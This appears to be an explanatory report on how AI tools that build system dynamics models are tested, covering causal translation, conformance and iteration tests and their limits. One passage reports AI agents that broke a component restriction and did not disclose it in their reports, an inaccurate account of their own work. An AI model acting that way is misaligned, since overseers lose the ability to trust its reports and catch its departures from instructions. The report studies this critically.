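# Judging AI tools that build simulation models: the limits of automated tests and how experts choose further criteria

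## Simulation models and the AI tools that build them

A simulation model is a description of some part of the world, exact enough that a computer can run it forward in time. Health agencies use such models to compare ways of slowing an epidemic, and companies use them to estimate how fast a new product will sell. Building one has usually taken training and a lot of patience. Over the past few years, researchers and software firms have produced AI modelling tools, which use a large language model (an AI system that takes in and generates text, such as the one behind ChatGPT) to build, edit or discuss a simulation model. Someone with no training can now type a question about rabbits and foxes and get a model back within minutes.

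Researchers in system dynamics (SD) have taken up the question of whether the models these tools build are any good. Jay Forrester founded this branch of modelling at MIT in the 1950s to study feedback in companies and societies. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues, 2025) proposed two kinds of automated test for the tools and warned that passing them would not be enough. Understanding that warning requires some background on what the models consist of and how the tools produce them.

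### Structure, behaviour and loops

System dynamics modellers distinguish a model's structure from its behaviour. Structure means the variables, the links or equations that connect them, and the feedback loops that these form. Behaviour means how the variables change over time when the model runs. Sterman (2001), in *System Dynamics Modeling*, describes the idea that structure gives rise to behaviour as a fundamental principle of the field, and adds that different people in the same structure tend to act in similar ways. Long-term behaviour also holds clues to the underlying structure, which is why a systems thinker who meets a problem first looks for its history and time graphs, according to the textbook chapter *Why Systems Surprise Us*.

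The simplest picture of structure is a causal loop diagram, which joins variables with arrows, each marked plus or minus, and has no equations. The tutorial *Causal Loop Diagrams* uses an old classroom example about chickens. More chickens lay more eggs, and more eggs hatch into more chickens, so a plus arrow runs in each direction between chickens and eggs. More chickens also make more road crossings, which leave fewer chickens, so a plus arrow runs from chickens to road crossings and a minus arrow runs back.

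The sign on an arrow is the link's polarity. A positive link means that both variables move in the same direction, other things equal, and a negative link means that they move in opposite directions. "Other things equal" matters because, as Sterman defines it, a plus means that when the cause rises, the effect ends up above where it would otherwise have been. A flock can shrink all month while eggs keep hatching, and the arrow from eggs to chickens is still a plus, because the flock would have shrunk faster without the eggs. "The fewer chickens, the fewer eggs" also describes a positive link, though both quantities fall. Schoenberg and colleagues note that this often confuses students, and it confuses some language models too.

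Loops also have signs. A loop's sign is the product of the signs of its links, counting each plus as +1 and each minus as −1. Chickens and eggs give (+1) × (+1) = +1, a reinforcing loop, which amplifies a change. Chickens and road crossings give (+1) × (−1) = −1, a balancing loop, which counteracts a change. A loop is therefore reinforcing if it has an even number of negative links and balancing if it has an odd number. *3 Feedback Structures* applies this rule to melting Arctic ice, where a loop with three positive and two negative links is reinforcing, so losing ice leads to losing more. A single wrong sign turns a reinforcing loop into a balancing one, or the reverse, even if every other link is right.

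### From arrows to equations

A causal loop diagram has no equations, so nobody can run it as a simulation. The chicken diagram has one loop that pushes the flock up and another that holds it back, but it doesn't show which loop dominates. To find out, a modeller needs a stock-and-flow model, which has equations. Stocks are quantities that accumulate, like water in a bathtub, and flows fill or drain them. People are surprisingly bad at reasoning about stocks and flows. Sterman reports that graduate students at an elite business school scored 46% on average when given a graph of the water running into and out of a tub and asked to sketch the water level.

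For the chickens, the stock is the flock and the basic equation is bookkeeping:

chickens next month = chickens now + hatchings − road deaths

The same causal loop diagram can describe a flock of chickens that grows, shrinks or levels off. Suppose a farm starts with 100 chickens, and each month every 100 chickens produce 20 new ones while 10 in every 100 are killed on the road. The flock grows to 110 after a month and about 314 after a year. If 30 in every 100 are killed each month instead, about 28 are left after a year. If crowding drives chickens onto the road, so that the share killed each month is 0.1% multiplied by the size of the flock, the flock grows from 100 and levels off at 200, where 40 hatchings a month balance 40 deaths.

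Sterman takes a more serious example, the spread of a new product, from a diagram through to a simulation. People who have adopted the product talk about it, which wins more adopters (a reinforcing loop), but each new adopter leaves one fewer person to win over (a balancing loop). With *P* potential adopters, *A* adopters and a total population *N*, the equations reduce to

adoption rate = *P* × *c* × (*A* / *N*) × *i*

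where *c* is how often each person has social contacts and *i* is the chance that a contact with an adopter leads to adoption. The modeller has to find values for *c* and *i*, from market research, similar products or expert opinion. When the model runs, adoption grows exponentially at first, then slows as the pool of potential adopters drains. The balancing loop takes over at the moment when the adoption rate peaks, which in these equations is when half the population has adopted. Sterman sets the resulting curve beside data for the spread of a successful new computer.

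Other kinds of simulation are structured differently from system dynamics models. An agent-based model gives each chicken, driver or household its own rules and lets them interact. The total, such as the size of the flock, results from these interactions and has no equation of its own. A physics solver starts from equations that physicists already trust, such as those for heat or fluid flow, divides space into small cells and computes the solution cell by cell. The user chooses the geometry, materials and boundary conditions. A system dynamics modeller has no such trusted equations for most social questions, so the equations are guesses about how the world works, whether a person or an AI tool writes them.

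### One request to an AI modelling tool

The tools that matter most for this report run on sd-ai, an open-source project that isee systems' *sd-ai Gateway* describes as an intermediary between modelling software and commercial AI. (isee systems makes Stella, a widely used modelling program.) The project has a generic part, which handles requests from the modelling software, and a set of interchangeable engines. An engine sends the user's request and the current model to a language model and returns model content. Each engine is a JavaScript class with two required functions, one that lists the inputs the engine accepts and one that generates the model. Schoenberg and colleagues include a dummy engine that ignores its input and always returns the same two links, between predators and prey, to show other developers how little code they need to write.

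The modeller types a request and may add a problem statement and background text. The background can be long and include material the language model has never seen, such as interview transcripts or a recent paper. The engine adds its own instructions. In sd-ai, these emphasize that models need feedback, because the diagrams produced during development tended to be long causal chains that never looped back. The engine also specifies a fixed format for the reply, a feature AI companies call structured output, so that the language model returns a list of links that a program can read rather than prose.

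isee systems' *AI Assistant*, the manual page for Stella's version of the tool, describes an example in which the user asks how rabbit and fox populations relate. The tool returns two links, each with a sentence of reasoning. The link from rabbits to foxes is positive because more rabbits mean more food, and the link from foxes to rabbits is negative because more foxes mean more predation. Stella draws the result as an ordinary diagram that the user can edit. For a model that simulates, the reply would also include equations, units and documentation. The user then adds to the diagram, adjusts it and asks how rabbits affect the availability of grass. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the engine sends the whole edited diagram with the new question.

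This time the reply includes an arrow from grass to rainfall. The manual suggests that the user might want to delete it, since grass would affect rainfall far more slowly than rabbits and foxes affect each other. The arrow is in the right format and may even be true, but it doesn't belong in a model of rabbits and foxes, and recognizing that requires some idea of what the model is for.

This back-and-forth was deliberate. An earlier tool, SDBot, built a whole diagram from the user's text in several passes, with worked examples in its instructions. Schoenberg and colleagues cut this to one pass without examples, partly because material from the examples had been appearing in the models. They also let the user start from an existing model, so that the language model would assist the modeller, not replace them.

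### Tools that draw, tools that calculate, tools that talk

Metcalf and Schoenberg (2026), in *BEAMS*, sort the engines by what they produce. Qualitative engines build causal loop diagrams, and quantitative engines build stock-and-flow models. Discussion engines, the main one being Seldon, return text about a model without changing it, such as why it behaves as it does, what to build next, or where an equation may be wrong. *Building and Learning with Models Using AI*, a 2025 conference abstract, introduced the quantitative engine and Seldon together, on the reasoning that language models are good at reorganising information that someone has already supplied.

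The distinction matters for judging the tools because each kind can fail in its own way. A diagram can have a missing arrow or a wrong sign. A stock-and-flow model can have those faults and also fail to run, mix up its units or contain an implausible number, and isee systems warns in its manual that generated models may have errors. A discussion engine can give a fluent but false explanation of a sound model. *Open Source Tools for AI Supported System Dynamics Modeling & Analysis*, a 2026 conference abstract on the sd-ai tools, reports that engines for bounded tasks, such as explaining a model or documenting its variables, perform more reliably than general model generators.

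In 2026 the tools also began to chain these jobs together. Stella now has what isee systems' *Using AI to Support Model Building* calls an interactive agent, which chooses which AI tools to call and can use Stella to check results along the way. isee systems' *Socrates* describes a cycle of building a model, simulating it, analysing the results, finding problems and revising. Before building, the Socrates agent asks the user what the problem is and what belongs inside the model. This is the maker's account of its own product, and it still leaves framing the problem and interpreting the results to the human modeller. A score for a single engine covers only one step of what such an agent does.

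### What an automated test can compare

Researchers have not agreed on how to check what these tools produce. *AI for System Dynamics* (Muthiah, Turan and El Sawah) reviews thirteen studies that used AI to build system dynamics models. Most of the studies used AI to draft causal diagrams, few went on to equations, and none covered the whole modelling process. Some calculated various accuracy scores, but most relied on a person reviewing the output.

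An automated test uses a program instead of a person to check the tool's output. The program sends the tool a fixed request, reads the model or text that comes back, and records a pass or a fail according to a rule that someone wrote in advance. The overall score is usually the share of tests passed. Because no human has to read the answers, a developer can rerun all the tests each time a new language model appears, which now happens often.

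Some tests score the tool's output against a reference answer. For the sentence "the more chickens there are, the more eggs there are", the reference answer is one positive link from chickens to eggs. A reversed arrow, a minus sign or an extra link counts as a failure. The reference answer can be synthetic, as in this example, or written by experts. Other tests have no reference answer and check only for a property that any acceptable model should have. For example, if the user asked for no more than five variables, the program counts the variables.

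Comparing a model with a reference answer works well when only one answer is right. But two competent modellers will draw the causes of road rage differently, and a strict comparison would fail one of them for no good reason. A test without a reference allows for such differences, but it will also pass a model whose five variables make no sense together.

Schoenberg and colleagues used one test of each type. They measured correctness by causal translation, which means turning plain-language causal statements into the links and polarities they state, and scored it against a synthetic reference. They measured instruction-following by conformance, which means obeying explicit demands about the model, such as required variables or a minimum number of loops. They had started with quality in general, which they expected to lead eventually to usefulness, and had tried to break it down into things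 a program could measure. At the time, they had objective criteria only for causal translation and conformance. The two tests therefore reflect what was measurable in early 2025, and the researchers never presented them as a full account of what makes a tool good.

After running the tests on eleven language models, they wrote that tests of correctness and instruction-following are "necessary but not sufficient" to determine how well people can use AI tools to build models. They said the tools still need to be assessed on the quality of the model structures they generate and on their usefulness for solving problems. They argued that people would need to collaborate to choose and write those further tests, and they launched the BEAMS Initiative, based at the University at Buffalo, to organise that collaboration. Their warning carries some weight because they build such a tool themselves, and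 Schoenberg works for the company that sells Stella. It leaves open which other criteria a tool should meet before anyone relies on its models, and who should decide.

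## What tests of correctness and instruction-following measure

The test of correctness measures how accurately an AI modelling tool turns written causal statements into a diagram, a skill Schoenberg and colleagues call causal translation. A program writes a short text of causal statements from a known diagram, the tool draws a diagram from the text, and the program compares the two diagrams. Their other measure, conformance, measures only whether the tool followed the user's instructions. Neither test requires anyone to decide whether a causal statement is true.

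### Frimbulators and whatajigs

The test program starts with a list of 56 invented nouns, such as frimbulator, whatajig and funkado, and forms all their plurals in the same way. It builds a small network of links from these nouns. Each link has a cause, an effect, a polarity and a direction. The direction, up or down, determines whether the sentence about the link begins with an increase or a decrease in the cause.

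A template then turns each link into an English sentence. A positive link from frimbulators to whatajigs becomes either "The more frimbulators there are, the more whatajigs there are" or "The less frimbulators there are, the fewer whatajigs there are" (the odd grammar comes from the template). A negative link becomes "the more, the fewer" or "the less, the more". The program joins the sentences and sends them to the tool as background text.

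Because the program built the text from the network, it already has the reference answer. The tool passes only if its diagram contains every link in the network, with the right sign, and no other links.

Of the 24 tests, four contain a single sentence each, one for every combination of polarity and direction. Fourteen contain one feedback loop each, half of them reinforcing and half balancing, and the direction alternates from link to link. The last six contain overlapping loops. Two have two loops, two have three and two have five. The largest networks have 22 links.

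Schoenberg and colleagues describe the single loops as having two to seven variables, but their appendix, *Log of all test failures*, includes loops with eight. The correct range is probably two to eight, since that gives seven lengths, one for each of the seven tests of each polarity.

The test uses nonsense words such as "frimbulators" so that the tool has to get the links between variables from the text. With a sentence about chickens and eggs, a language model could draw the arrow from background knowledge alone, and it might add things the text doesn't mention, such as a fox. Nonsense words also ensure that there is a single right answer, because the test contains all the information there is about them.

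The test is clean but narrow because its text has no complicated sentences, correlations presented as causes, or irrelevant facts. Metcalf and Schoenberg describe it as an assessment of a tool's most basic ability to build models.

Invented words also cause some failures that have little to do with causality. In the log, Llama 3.3 turned "ocs" into "Osc" and split "refluppers" in two. The scoring program treats a misspelt variable as a new one, so it records a false link and a missing link. OpenAI's o3-mini failed for renaming one variable "Frimbulator Count", which a human modeller might consider an improvement. But Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite made a real modelling mistake when it named a variable "Fewer Frimbulators". A variable should be a quantity that can go up or down, so its name should not include "fewer".

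The four single-sentence tests were harder than they look. At least six of the eleven language models in the 2025 study added a link from whatajigs back to frimbulators that the text never mentions. The engine's built-in instructions are a likely cause, because they stress the importance of feedback. The test sentence contains no loop, so a language model that follows those instructions has to make one up. All five of o3-mini's failures, across two settings for how long it reasons, included such a link.

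### A loop worked by hand

One of the tests is a reinforcing loop of five variables. With the directions alternating, its sentences would run like this:

| Sentence | Correct sign | Sign if "fewer" is taken as a minus |
|---|---|---|
| The less exemintes there are, the fewer ocs there are. | + | − |
| The more ocs there are, the more maxabizers there are. | + | + |
| The less maxabizers there are, the fewer marticatenes there are. | + | − |
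| The more marticatenes there are, the more refluppers there are. | + | + |
| The less refluppers there are, the fewer exemintes there are. | + | − |

In every sentence the two variables move in the same direction, so every link is positive. Multiplying the signs gives:

(+1) × (+1) × (+1) × (+1) × (+1) = +1

The loop is reinforcing. Now suppose that the tool marks a link as negative whenever the sentence describes a decrease. Three signs come out wrong:

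(−1) × (+1) × (−1) × (+1) × (−1) = −1

The loop has become balancing, although every arrow joins the right two variables and points the right way.

OpenAI's GPT-4o found every link in all 24 tests and added no false ones, but it failed 14 tests, each time because it marked positive links as negative where the sentence described a decrease. For the five-variable reinforcing loop, it got three signs wrong.

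A feedback loop with an even number of wrong signs keeps its type, reinforcing or balancing. GPT-4o got two signs wrong in the three-variable reinforcing loop, for example, and the loop was still reinforcing. Ten of its 14 failures were on single loops. Based on a count of the wrong signs in the log, five of these loops changed type and five did not. If the program had checked only loop type, it would have passed half of these faulty diagrams. Checking every link is a stricter test, and the right one, because a modeller reads the arrows one at a time when explaining a diagram to a client.

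GPT-4o passed the single-sentence test with the "less, fewer" wording, and it passed the loops of two and four variables. It could therefore handle the wording, but not reliably when several such sentences came in a row.

### The same task on real texts

Before the frimbulator tests, Hosseinichimeh and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on real writing, using SDBot, the forerunner of the sd-ai engine. Morecroft (2025) reproduces and criticizes their paper in *Reflections on System Dynamics in 2025*. They collected 20 causal loop diagrams from textbooks and journal articles, along with the passages of 19 to 470 words that described them. They deleted the phrase "feedback loop" from the passages so that it wouldn't hint at the answer, then counted how many of the published links and loops SDBot recovered from the text.

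On average, it found 59% of the links and 66% of the loops. The share of links it found ranged from 24% to 100%, depending on the passage.

A second experiment used written answers from 30 people, none of them system dynamics experts, to a question about a complicated environmental problem. Three modellers had turned each answer into a diagram by hand. SDBot found 56% of the links in their diagrams and agreed with them about feedback loops in 83% of cases. But the modellers had found no loops in 25 of the 30 answers, so a program that always reported "no loops" would also have scored 83%. SDBot found any loops in only two of the five answers that contained them.

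The 59% score on real text and the perfect score on frimbulators measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that tools fail on real text. The frimbulator test measures only how well a tool reads what the writer wrote, while a score on real text also depends on how well it fills in what the writer left out. Hosseinichimeh and colleagues report that most of the missing links weren't in the passages, probably because the writers thought them too obvious to mention. Where a passage spelled out every link, SDBot often came close to the published diagram.

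Hosseinichimeh and colleagues counted the reference links that SDBot found, so extra links did not lower its score, whereas a single extra link means failure in the causal translation test.

SDBot was also prone to the mistake GPT-4o made. In a passage by Forrester, late deliveries make a product less attractive, which reduces the order rate. The output printed in the paper includes the correct explanation, that reduced attractiveness leads to a decrease in orders, but wrongly marks the link from attractiveness to order rate as negative. To catch such errors, the developers had added a second pass that checked each sign against the text, and they reported no wrong signs in their 50 test cases. Schoenberg and colleagues dropped the second pass from sd-ai because they thought structured output had made it unnecessary. GPT-4o's 14 failures suggest that some language models still needed it.

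Morecroft, who has taught system dynamics for decades, found SDBot far weaker than a skilled modeller at leaving out many possible links and keeping the few that drive the behaviour. Neither scoring method gives credit for leaving out a link that the text mentions but the model doesn't need.

### Counting variables and loops

The conformance tests use two real topics, the American Revolution and road rage. The tool receives a problem statement and some background text, and has to explain the topic in terms of feedback. The program adds one of nine instructions to this request, which makes 18 tests.

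One instruction names three variables that the model must include. For the Revolution these are taxation, anti-British sentiment and colonial identity, and for road rage they are traffic congestion, driver stress and accidents. Two instructions limit the number of variables (at least 10, or no more than 5), and two limit the number of loops (at least 8, or no more than 4). The other four limit both, for example at least 6 loops with no more than 15 variables.

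The program then counts. Extra variables and links do no harm unless they break one of the stated limits.

The test measures whether the tool can adjust the level of detail to suit the user, so it requires a subject that can be explained at more than one level of detail. A historian, for example, can reasonably explain the American Revolution with five variables or with fifty. Frimbulators wouldn't work because a text about them has only one correct diagram, and asking for a simpler version would mean asking for a wrong answer.

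Some of the instructions are much harder to follow than others. Including three named variables is easy, and no language model failed to do it in 2025. Reaching a given number of variables is harder, but a language model can do it by lengthening a list. Instructions about loops are harder still, because loops depend on how all the arrows connect, and adding one arrow can create several loops or none.

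### Two hard cases

Suppose a user asks for at least eight loops about the American Revolution, and the tool returns a diagram with four variables: taxation, wig sales, rainfall in Boston and the price of oats. An arrow runs from each variable to each of the others. The diagram contains 20 loops (6 of two variables, 8 of three and 6 of four), so it passes a test that counts loops, although hardly any of its arrows make sense.

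Suppose the background text supports only three loops but the user demands eight. A careful modeller would draw three and tell the client that the text doesn't support any more. A tool that did the same would fail the instruction-following test, while one that added five invented loops would pass.

In 2025, all eleven language models failed a test that asked for at least eight loops about the American Revolution. Six models returned exactly three loops, and OpenAI's o1 returned the most, with six. Seven of the eleven passed the same test on road rage, so the trouble probably lies in the topic or its background text rather than in a general inability to draw eight loops. The scores alone can't show whether the models missed loops that existed or declined to invent more.

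Schoenberg and colleagues interpret the shortage of loops as a tendency to simplify. They suggest that users ask for more variables by name and trust the language model to fill in the links. This may well produce a bigger diagram, but the conformance score would be the same whether or not the evidence supported the added loops.

### Adding to a model without breaking it

Modellers usually build a diagram in stages and don't want a new request to erase earlier work. The BEAMS Initiative therefore added a third test, model iteration. The tool receives a partly finished model made of nonsense nouns, a few new sentences, and an instruction to add them to the model.

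Suppose an existing model has a link from funkados to maxabizers and another from maxabizers to whoziewhats, and the new sentence is "The more balacks there are, the more funkados there are." To pass, the tool must return the new link from balacks to funkados exactly once, keep both old links and add nothing else. It fails if it also adds a link from whoziewhats to balacks to close the loop. BEAMS has eight such tests for causal loop diagrams and nine for stock-and-flow models.

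This is closer to real work than translating a text from scratch, though the language is just as simple. The tests also assume that the existing model is right, so a tool gets no credit for noticing a mistaken link, which a human colleague might well point out.

### Scores in March 2025

Schoenberg and colleagues ran the translation and conformance tests on one engine with eleven different language models. The results are now mainly of historical interest:

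| Language model | Causal translation (24 tests) | Conformance (18 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 preview | 100% | 83.3% |
| o1 | 100% | 72.2% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 91.7% | 66.7% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 87.5% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 50.0% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.0% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o | 41.7% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.8% | 72.2% |
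| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 16.7% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.2% | 72.2% |

The paper gives the average translation score as 49.6%, but the scores in its table average about 53%. The average conformance score it gives, 66.7%, matches the table.

Correctness and instruction-following were largely separate. o1 passed every translation test and GPT-4o mini passed one of 24, yet they had the same score for conformance to instructions. GPT-4o mini was fairly good at producing a diagram of the right size but very bad at getting the signs and links right.

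Wrong signs were the biggest problem in translation. Of the 123 failed tests, 60 had only wrong signs, and another 44 had more than one kind of fault. Only two failed solely because a link was missing. In conformance, 40 of the 66 failures came from drawing too few loops. Even GPT-4.5, the best model overall, failed three conformance tests, all on the American Revolution. In one, it returned nine variables instead of the required ten. This near miss scores the same as a diagram with no loops at all, which DeepSeek-R1 produced several times.

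### Scores in 2026

By May 2026 BEAMS had tests for stock-and-flow models too, and Metcalf and Schoenberg published scores for seven newer language models. Metcalf and Schoenberg presented the same figures at the International System Dynamics Conference in July. The first three columns of scores are for causal loop diagrams, and the last three are for stock-and-flow models:

| Language model | Diagram: translation | Diagram: iteration | Diagram: conformance | Stock-and-flow: translation | Stock-and-flow: iteration | Stock-and-flow: conformance |
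|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 87.5% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 77.8% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 100% | 100% | 72.2% | 77.8% | 88.9% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.8% | 62.5% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 77.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 88.9% | 88.9% | 77.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 62.5% | 72.2% | 88.9% | 77.8% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview | 87.5% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 77.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
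| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.3% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 88.9% | 44.4% | 66.7% |

AI companies have released stronger language models since, so the table is best read as a record of early 2026.

Translation is close to solved for diagrams. The seven new models average 93%, compared with 53% for the eleven models in the 2025 group. The comparison is rough because the 2025 group included several small, cheap models, but the lowest score in the new group is 83%. A test that nearly every tool passes can still identify a bad tool, but it no longer does much to distinguish between good ones.

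Conformance improved less. The average for diagrams rose from 67% to 76%, and the best score rose from 15 of 18 tests to 16. If the background text doesn't support some of the requested loops, even a much better language model may keep failing those tests unless it becomes more willing to invent loops, so a higher conformance score isn't always an improvement.

Average conformance drops to 50% for stock-and-flow models, and Claude Opus 4.6 passes 6 tests, down from 13 on the same number of tests. One possible reason is that a model with equations needs more variables to express the same idea. Even the simplest chicken farm model needs five: the flock, hatchings, road deaths and the two monthly rates. A limit of five variables therefore leaves little room for modeling the American Revolution. Metcalf and Schoenberg also mention that language models tend to expand a model's scope.

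The newest and most expensive language models were not consistently the best. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest overall score for diagrams, ahead of the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. Metcalf and Schoenberg suggest that the more elaborate models may "overthink", but they haven't tested this. That explanation would fit the tasks, where the right answer is often to copy what the text states and add nothing.

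The suite also tests other skills. The tools that build diagrams passed at most one of the three causal reasoning tests, which check for mechanisms that experts consider essential. Describing an error is evidently easier for these systems than fixing it in a working model. When the tools that build stock-and-flow models had to correct known errors in a model, they succeeded in 0% to 43% of cases. Seldon, the discussion engine, only had to point out and explain the errors, and it succeeded in 71% to 100% of cases, depending on the language model.

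### Running the tests on a local machine

All seven of those language models run on their makers' servers, which some modellers can't use, for instance because they work with confidential health data. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (Leitch, 2026) used the 53 tests for causal loop diagrams to compare cloud models with openly available models running on a single powerful desktop computer. The cloud models passed between 75% and 89% of the tests, and the local ones between 47% and 77%. Leitch reported the best result from several settings for each local model, which somewhat inflates their scores.

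The gap between local and cloud models varies by type of test. Kimi K2.5, the best local model overall, did as well as or better than most of the cloud models on translation and conformance, passing 23 of 24 and 16 of 18 tests, but it passed only one of the eight model iteration tests. Qwen 3.5 passed 23 translation tests in its best configuration and no iteration tests. Most of the cloud models passed between five and eight iteration tests, though OpenAI's o4-mini also passed only one. Local models usually failed by dropping links from the existing diagram while adding new arrows to close loops.

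The exception was GLM-5, which passed six iteration tests but only 15 translation tests. Leitch can't explain why it did so well at iteration. The result suggests that extending a diagram is a separate skill from reading a text, even though both tests use the same simple sentences.

Scores also depended on how Leitch ran each language model. Leitch tested two compressed versions of DeepSeek V3.2, each with different software. Both passed 37 of the 53 tests, but one did better at translation and iteration, while the other passed more conformance tests (17 against 11). GLM-5 fell from 60% overall to 34% when Leitch raised the setting that controls how random its output is. A score therefore applies to a particular combination of engine, instructions, language model and settings, and can change if any of them changes.

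For someone choosing a tool, the separate scores matter more than the total. Kimi K2.5 scored a respectable 77% overall and would be a reasonable choice for turning a finished description into a diagram, but a modeller building up a diagram over several requests would probably find links disappearing.

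## Why passing these tests is necessary but not sufficient

Scores like these help a modeller rule a tool out. They are much weaker grounds for trusting one, which is the point Schoenberg and colleagues were making when they called their tests necessary but not sufficient. They didn't spell out the reasoning, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody can rely on a tool that misstates what they tell it.
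2. Nobody can steer a tool that ignores their instructions.
3. Some models match the text, follow every instruction and are still unfit for use.
4. So a dependable tool has to pass both checks, but passing them doesn't show that a tool is dependable.

One convincing example of a model that passes these tests but is unfit is enough to show that passing is not sufficient. Showing that passing is necessary is harder, because it depends on the claims about relying on a tool and steering it, which must hold for dependable tools in general.

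A dependable tool needs the ability these tests measure, which is slightly different from a perfect score. For example, few modellers would call o3-mini unreliable because of its "Frimbulator Count".

### Necessary for what?

Suppose a hospital manager gives a tool ten pages of interview notes and asks for a diagram. If the tool gets the signs on the arrows wrong as often as GPT-4o did in 2025, the manager has to check every arrow against the notes, which is much of the work of drawing the diagram by hand.

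The dummy engine in sd-ai returns the same predator-prey diagram whatever the user asks for. The diagram is correct, but it does not help someone modelling a hospital. Under the published rules, the engine would still pass six of the 18 conformance tests, because those six set only upper limits and the diagram's two-variable loop stays within all of them.

Neither claim holds for every use of a tool. A modeller who is brainstorming wants ideas that aren't in the notes yet. *Building and Learning with Models Using AI* presents the discussion engine Seldon as a tool for exploration and ideation as well as analysis. When a modeller is exploring ideas, a link that none of the interviewees mentioned may be the most valuable part of the reply, yet it would count as an error in the translation test. Even a wrong sign does little harm in a brainstorm, since the modeller will redraw the diagram anyway.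 Harm can come later if someone mistakes the brainstormed arrows for findings from the interviews.

Instructions can be mistaken too. The manager might tell the tool to leave out staff turnover when half the interviewees talked about nurses resigning. A tool that obeys will produce a worse model than one that objects. Metcalf and Schoenberg describe conformance as a measure of controllability, and it would be odd to call a tool controllable if it overruled its user. But their suite includes tests that reward a tool for pointing out what is wrong with a model, so they evidently don't want blind obedience. A tool can leave out staff turnover as instructed and add a note that the interviews suggest it matters. The conformance test scores only the model, so the note wouldn't affect the score.

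The main problem is a tool that departs from its instructions without telling the user. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) asked AI agents to build models of physical devices using only components from a standard library. Several agents broke this rule in models that still fitted the measurements, and none disclosed it in their reports. The violations were discovered only when someone read the model files.

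The claims about reliance and steering therefore hold in a narrower form. Accurate translation and attention to instructions are necessary if people want to hand work to a tool without checking every line, but not for every use.

### A product with no limit to its market

A model of how a new product spreads, for example, can pass both checks and still be unfit. Suppose a marketing manager gives a tool one sentence of background: "The more adopters there are, the more new adopters they bring in." The product has 100 adopters, and their number is growing at a continuous rate of 20% a week.

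A tool that translates the sentence faithfully returns a single reinforcing loop. If *A* is the number of adopters, the equation is

new adopters per week = 0.2 × *A*

which means exponential growth. After *t* weeks there are

*A*(*t*) = 100 × e^(0.2*t*)

adopters, where e is about 2.718. But the manager forgot to mention that only 100,000 people could ever want the product. With that limit the equation becomes

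new adopters per week = 0.2 × *A* × (1 − *A* / 100,000)

where the part in brackets is the share of the market still left to win over. This is Sterman's adoption equation with *c* × *i* = 0.2, and its solution is

*A*(*t*) = 100,000 / (1 + 999 × e^(−0.2*t*))

The two models give these numbers of adopters:

| Week | Faithful to the sentence | With a market of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
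| 10 | 739 | 734 |
| 20 | 5,460 | 5,180 |
| 30 | 40,300 | 28,800 |
| 40 | 298,000 | 74,900 |
| 50 | 2.2 million | 95,700 |

At week 10 the models differ by five adopters. At week 50 the faithful model has 22 adopters for every person in the market.

The faithful model would get full marks for translation, because it contains the loop in the manager's sentence and nothing else. It is also small enough to stay within any upper limit on variables or loops that a user is likely to set. A tool that added a balancing loop for the shrinking market would produce a better model of the world but fail because of the extra links.

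The real test uses nonsense words, and a good tool might add nothing when the text is about frimbulators but still add a market limit when it is about products. The test can't show whether it would, because frimbulators are invented and there are no facts about them for the text to leave out. Schoenberg and colleagues accept this restriction, describing causal translation as a measure for cases where the text spells out every causal relationship. They also think conformance reflects the ability to produce a reasonable model structure, which seems too generous for a test that only counts variables and loops and looks for three names.

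Whether the exponential model is unfit also depends on how the manager uses it. In week 10 it would be fine for ordering stock for week 14, when its forecast is about 1.5% too high, but using it to decide how big a factory to build for next year would be ruinous.

### Ten weeks of sales

Comparing the model with sales so far probably wouldn't reveal the mistake to the manager. The gap at week 10 is only five adopters, or 0.6%, and real sales are much noisier than that. If each adopter wins over others at random, at an average rate of 20% a week, chance alone makes the total at week 10 vary by about 69 adopters in either direction (one standard deviation).

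Knowing that there is some limit doesn't help much either. Markets of 50,000 and one million have almost the same number of adopters at week 10 (730 and 738), but by week 50 they have about 48,900 and 688,000.

Philosophers call this underdetermination, when the available evidence is compatible with more than one theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The shopper can't have bought six oranges, but could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. Underdetermination is transient if later evidence could settle the matter, and permanent otherwise. It is transient in the adoption example, because by week 30 the two models are more than 11,000 adopters apart and the manager can easily see which is closer to the actual number.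 But the company may have started building the factory by then.

The size of the market can take even longer to show up in the data. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of growth curves in which the limit has no effect until growth is halfway to it. If adoption followed such a curve, it would be exactly exponential until 50,000 people had adopted, in about week 31, and even perfect data up to that point would contain no information about the size of the market. Something like this could easily happen with a real product, because the first customers are often enthusiasts. If they behave differently from everyone else, their purchases reveal little about how many other people will follow.

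When the forecast finally fails, the manager can tell that something in the model is wrong, but not what. The market may be running out, a competitor may have cut its prices, or the sales department may have changed how it counts customers. Astronomers had the same problem when Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory, guessed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist, and the error turned out to be in Newton's theory.

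### Open and closed systems

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued from problems like these, in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system, meaning prove that it is true. Such proof is possible only in a closed system, one with no outside influences or unknowns, as in pure mathematics.

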